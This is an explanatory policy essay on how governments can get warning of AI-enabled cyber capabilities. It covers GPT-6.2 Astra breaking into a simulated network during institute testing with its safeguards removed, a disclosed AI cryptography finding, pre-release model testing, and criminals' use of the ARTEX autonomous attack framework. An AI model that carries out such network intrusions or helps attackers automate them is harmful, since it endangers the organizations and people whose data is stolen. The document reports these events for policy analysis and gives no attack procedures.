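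The institute also built a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers considered likely attacks in advance, had the security design reviewed, and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

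The test conditions favoured the model. The testers had switched off its safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version. The missing safeguards matter less for strategic surprise, because a rival state would not restrain its own model during an attack.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "a lot longer". If people who measure these abilities for a living can be so wrong, a two-year contest cannot be a government's main source of warning. The contest can show that an ability exists, but someone has to keep testing new models to learn when it becomes cheap and reliable.

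### When companies find out first

DARPA's founders assumed that the government could anticipate new technologies by funding the research. In AI, employees of the company that built a model are now often the first to see a new ability. For example, OpenAI tested Astra before releasing it and could not rule out that the model had reached what the company calls the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

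The most important case so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They wrote that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and they are keeping their methods secret.

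Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the call the same day, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

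The government learned of the weaknesses before any publicly known attack, as preventing strategic surprise requires. But it learned of them because two companies looked for them and chose to report them. A laboratory in a rival country would presumably tell its own government instead. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so keeping the methods secret may help only for a limited time.

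DARPA can still do things the companies have less reason to do, such as testing weapons or paying for proofs that anyone can use. But the government can no longer learn what the strongest models can do from DARPA's research alone.

### Testing models before release

Early access to new models gives the government another source of warning. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

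Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards. If a tester asks an ordinary model to break into a copy of a hospital's network, the model may refuse, and the tester won't learn whether it could have succeeded. When the safeguards are weaker, the tester can see whether the attack works, how long it takes and which defences stop it. Officials can then warn hospitals before the model is released.

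Such a test can also help predict what attackers will soon have. If freely available models reach the same level six months later, for example, a test in January shows roughly what criminals will be able to do in July. The forecast depends on an accurate estimate of the delay, and it does not cover a secret model that a rival has trained for its own use.

The agreements are voluntary, and the tests become less useful as models improve. Once a model succeeds every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, the test cannot measure how much better the next model is. GAO reported in November 2026 that there were no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI attacks or defends. With poor tests, a government could miss a model's dangers even if it had early access. Better tests are a natural subject for DARPA, which already funds such work through AIQ and includes it in AI Forge's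 agenda.

### What attackers used in autumn 2026

Attackers can download the finalists' systems as easily as maintainers can, and a program called ARTEX shows how much harm publication can do. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorized security testing, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. Attackers have used ARTEX since at least August, and in some cases went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, they stole the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

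Another campaign went through a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. The FBI's alert describes access to more than 2,250 of the service's downstream customers, but the version reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. The attackers may therefore have entered far fewer customers' systems.

The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. He denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Other people already had copies, which he could not recall, just as DARPA could not recall the finalists' systems. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

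However, the finalists' systems search source code for flaws and write patches, whereas ARTEX breaks into networks and steals data. None of the finalists' systems is among the six attack programs, including ARTEX, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named when it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

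Attackers also had little need for a tool that finds new flaws. The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In early 2026 an attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*. The attacker got in through weak or reused passwords on control pages open to the internet. Arete, which investigates such incidents, found that ARTEX users also look for poorly protected logins and guest accounts with too many rights.

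This evidence covers common criminals better than careful spies. ARTEX sets off many alarms, so investigators notice it. An intelligence service could run a finalist's system on its own computers, find a new flaw and exploit it quietly, and nobody would know which tool it had used. But such a service can afford to build its own tools, so it gains less from the finalists' systems than a volunteer maintainer does.

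Keeping the tools secret would not have kept capable models from attackers. On the ARTEX installations investigators examined, attackers mostly used cheap models from China's DeepSeek, which had no noticeable safeguards against this kind of work. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from attackers.

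Convenient packaging still matters, because ARTEX lets people with little skill attack many targets at once. Anything that makes the finalists' systems easier for maintainers to run, as OSS-CRS does, also makes them easier for attackers to run. So far the public evidence favours publishing tools that find and repair flaws in source code, but the same reasoning would not justify publishing a tool like ARTEX.

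### Finding flaws faster than anyone can install repairs

Basic hardening stopped many of these attacks. According to Arete, the FortiGate attacker struggled in networks with up-to-date patches and properly enforced access controls. The NCSC believes good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. Zero Energy is evidence against this view. Its designers had taken care over security, but GPT-6.2 Astra still got in every time. A design review is weaker protection than the proofs in HACMS, but few networks have such proofs.

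Finding flaws now takes far less time than installing the fixes. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can do in hours a security assessment that once took several people six months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. Installing patches can still take weeks or months, according to the two senators' November letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

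The delay matters more as attackers speed up. When a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to learn where the flaw was. A simple example shows how long an operator is then exposed:

| Days attackers need to build an attack | Days the operator needs to install the patch | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 29 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |

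If AI cuts the attackers' work from 20 days to one, the operator is exposed for almost three times as long. Writing the patch an hour sooner does not shorten this period, so the AI Cyber Challenge sped up a step that is no longer the main source of delay.

Operators have good reasons to be slow. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can automate more freely because they can easily tell whether an attack has worked. Defenders often have no such signal, and they are changing systems that people are using. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that a bad patch can disconnect a company's staff as effectively as an attack, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". One option GAO lists for policymakers is to require human approval for AI's most consequential security actions. This would prevent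 some accidents, but it would also delay repairs until a person approved them.

Nobody has a good measurement of how far defenders have fallen behind. The senators give no data for their "weeks or months", and GAO's finding about the lack of accepted criteria applies here too. In early November, British officials had seen record numbers of repairs but no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both observations can be true because the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses. The many newly discovered flaws may not yet have had their full effect.

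The senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, want a national contest to show that AI can shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting people from it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop independent ways to measure the results. The senators also want ways to block attacks before a permanent repair is ready. In the example of the 64-letter name, a network filter could reject longer names while the operator tests the patch. This contest would be more useful than the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended with the patch. The senators did not mention DARPA, although it has already run two contests of this kind.

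A more lasting solution is to have fewer flaws to patch. Stamos told Otto that AI could find flaws in nearly all of the world's basic software, that much of it may need to be rebuilt as a result, and that "nobody is doing that". That last claim is slightly unfair to DARPA, which pays for such rebuilding through TRACTOR and PROVERS, though on a tiny scale compared with the amount of code in use.

The cryptography case is the best evidence that preparation can limit a surprise. Researchers had developed the post-quantum standards because they feared quantum computers, so replacements were ready when AI found a different problem. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI still have to finish switching their own systems. They had planned to finish several years from now, but now aim for the first half of 2027. Organizations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably need longer.

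### Does the government want every flaw fixed?

DARPA's mission includes creating surprise for adversaries. American spies and military hackers can use a secret flaw in a rival's software only until someone repairs it, so the Department of Defense has an interest in leaving some flaws unfixed. But a repair usually protects Americans too, because both countries run much of the same software.

When a government keeps a software flaw secret, others can end up exploiting it. The NSA developed an attack called EternalBlue that used one such flaw, and the attack leaked in 2017. Other attackers then used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

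The White House published its policy for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017. When an agency learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the software's maker. The policy favours disclosure unless the government has a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. If the officials keep the flaw secret, they must reconsider the decision every year. The Commerce and Treasury departments take part, but so do the Pentagon and the CIA, and the NSA runs the secretariat.

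AI strengthens the case for disclosure because it makes a rival more likely to find the same flaw. If a rival has a 10% chance of finding a flaw each year, the chance that it is still secret after two years is 81%. If AI raises the rival's chance to 50% a year, the chance of secrecy falls to 25%. In the AI Cyber Challenge, an average of nearly three of the seven systems found each flaw. This overlap was probably higher than it would be between real rivals because every team had to search the same code, but rivals also search the same popular programs.

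DARPA's public work mostly favours fixing weaknesses, though secret programmes such as Bordeaux may have other aims. The cryptography case suggests that the wider government does not always put spying first either. It urged everyone to change standards, which gave up much of its chance to exploit the weaknesses in future, although someone who has stored old encrypted messages might still use them. The public cannot tell how long officials knew about the weaknesses before acting, because Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.
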